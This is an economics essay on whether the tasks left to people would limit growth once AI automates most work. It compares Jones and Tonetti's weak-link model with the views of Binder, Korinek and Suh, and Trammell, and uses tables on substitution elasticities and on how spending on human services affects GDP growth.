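If machines can't do every task, people may be the scarce resource. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that the tasks left to people would hold back the whole economy. Production in their model needs every task, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another. They call the tasks that limit output weak links.

Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that now account for a share s of costs. Output then rises by the factor

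**(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))**

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. If machines took over half of what people are now paid to do, or about a third of GDP, output would rise by less than a fifth. At σ = 0.75 it would more than triple.

Computers offer some support for a low σ. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of business income has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Firms have so much computing that an extra unit is worth very little to them.

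If people always had to do 5% of tasks, growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. That rate seems to have been close to zero for most of the American economy. In an earlier version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti add that labour's share of income would rise to 100%.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth accelerates slowly. If automation continues as it has since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, output becomes infinite around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak-link tasks. Jones (2026) likewise concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will not speed up much until machines do the vast majority of these tasks. These forecasts are rough, partly because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks firms had automated in each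 decade.

### One task in twenty

Binder replies that workers can move to the tasks that still need people. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers.

Suppose a workshop has 100 workers and 20 equally important tasks, with five workers on each. Machines then take over 19 of the tasks, and all 100 workers move to the last one. The workshop can now produce 20 times as much, if it has enough machines to do 20 times as much of the other 19 tasks.

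Korinek and Suh derive the same number formally. When machines can do 95% of tasks, labour becomes scarce only once machines do 19 times as much work as people. Until then, an extra machine adds as much output as an extra worker, and the economy grows as if automation were complete.

Growth doesn't stop there either, unless tasks must be combined in fixed proportions. The table uses Korinek and Suh's production function to show output as a multiple of what the workers could produce alone. Capital is measured so that 1 is the amount at which labour becomes scarce.

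| Capital | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 37 | 38 |
| 4 | 20 | 57 | 70 |
| 8 | 20 | 68 | 119 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 72 | 400 |

Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a much smaller gain in output, only 3.6-fold with s = 95% and σ = 0.3, because it keeps the same amount of labour on the remaining tasks. Moving the other workers to those tasks multiplies the gain by 20, which gives the 72 in the table. Binder's arithmetic is therefore sound, and a twentyfold gain is a conservative estimate if all the workers can move.

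That condition is demanding, though. If the last task is specialised electrical work and only a quarter of the workforce can learn it, production can grow fivefold. If only the people who already do this work can do it, production can't grow at all without longer hours or better tools. The fraction also has to be a share of the work people do now, not of all tasks. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, machines already do about 61% of all tasks. If people kept 5% of all tasks, their share would fall from 39% to 5%, which allows about an eightfold increase in production before labour becomes scarce.

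Binder also expects engineers to automate the last tasks by the time the economy has grown twentyfold, which takes 4.3 doublings. If the first doubling takes four to six years and later ones take 1.2 to 2.2 years, engineers would have about 8 to 13 years. This may be enough, since rising wages for the last human jobs would make automating them very profitable, but Binder's expectation is a forecast about technology that input-output tables can't support.

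Which tasks are left to people matters as much as how many. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep doing for decades are caring for a confused patient at night, teaching kindergarten, rewiring a renovated building, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Of these, only the rewiring and perhaps the negotiating have much to do with making steel or machine tools, and a new factory can have wiring that suits robots.

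Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) similarly argues that once the remaining weak links no longer involve human labour, a low elasticity of substitution between human and machine tasks stops mattering, and energy is more likely to limit growth. The post predicts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever human tasks growth requires, and that the economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040. Growth in Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13% by then. The two forecasts differ mainly because of when they expect robots to match people at general physical work, not how fast they expect an economy could grow afterwards.

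### Physical output and GDP

People may still want other people to sing to them, teach their children or hear their confessions. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society keeps human by choice, such as those of priests and judges. These jobs needn't slow the production of machines, but they could slow GDP growth.

Real GDP growth is the average growth rate of different products, weighted by how much people spend on each. Suppose output of machine-made goods grows 28% a year while the amount of human services stays the same.

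| Share of spending on human services | Real GDP growth per year | Doubling time of GDP (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28% | 2.4 |
| 20% | 23% | 3.1 |
| 50% | 14% | 4.9 |
| 80% | 5.7% | 12 |
| 95% | 1.4% | 49 |

In every row, the number of machines and tonnes of steel doubles every 2.4 years. Services can take a high share of spending even if people care much more about goods. In Forethought's essay on labour as a luxury, Trammell gives an example in which machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services only one. Each extra unit of goods adds less satisfaction than the one before. When each person has two units of goods and one of services, services take 12% of consumer spending at market prices. With five units of goods they take 52%, and with ten units 99%, because another unit of goods is then worth almost nothing.

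Demand for services provided by people slows GDP growth only if people spend most of their income on consumption. If 70% of spending goes on new capital, these services can't make up more than 30% of GDP, so they can't reduce its growth by more than 30%. A country that reinvested heavily to outbuild a rival could therefore see rapid growth in both GDP and industrial output, while one that consumed most of its income might report slow GDP growth even as its industry grew rapidly.

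Trammell doubts that human services will account for most spending in the long run. Arts, entertainment and recreation are now 1.1% of American GDP, and machines will keep producing new things to buy. The original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from more than half in 1940 to less than a fifth now, because other companies invented drinks that people liked. A concert also takes an evening that its audience could spend on something else, so as the alternatives improve, some people would turn down even a free ticket.
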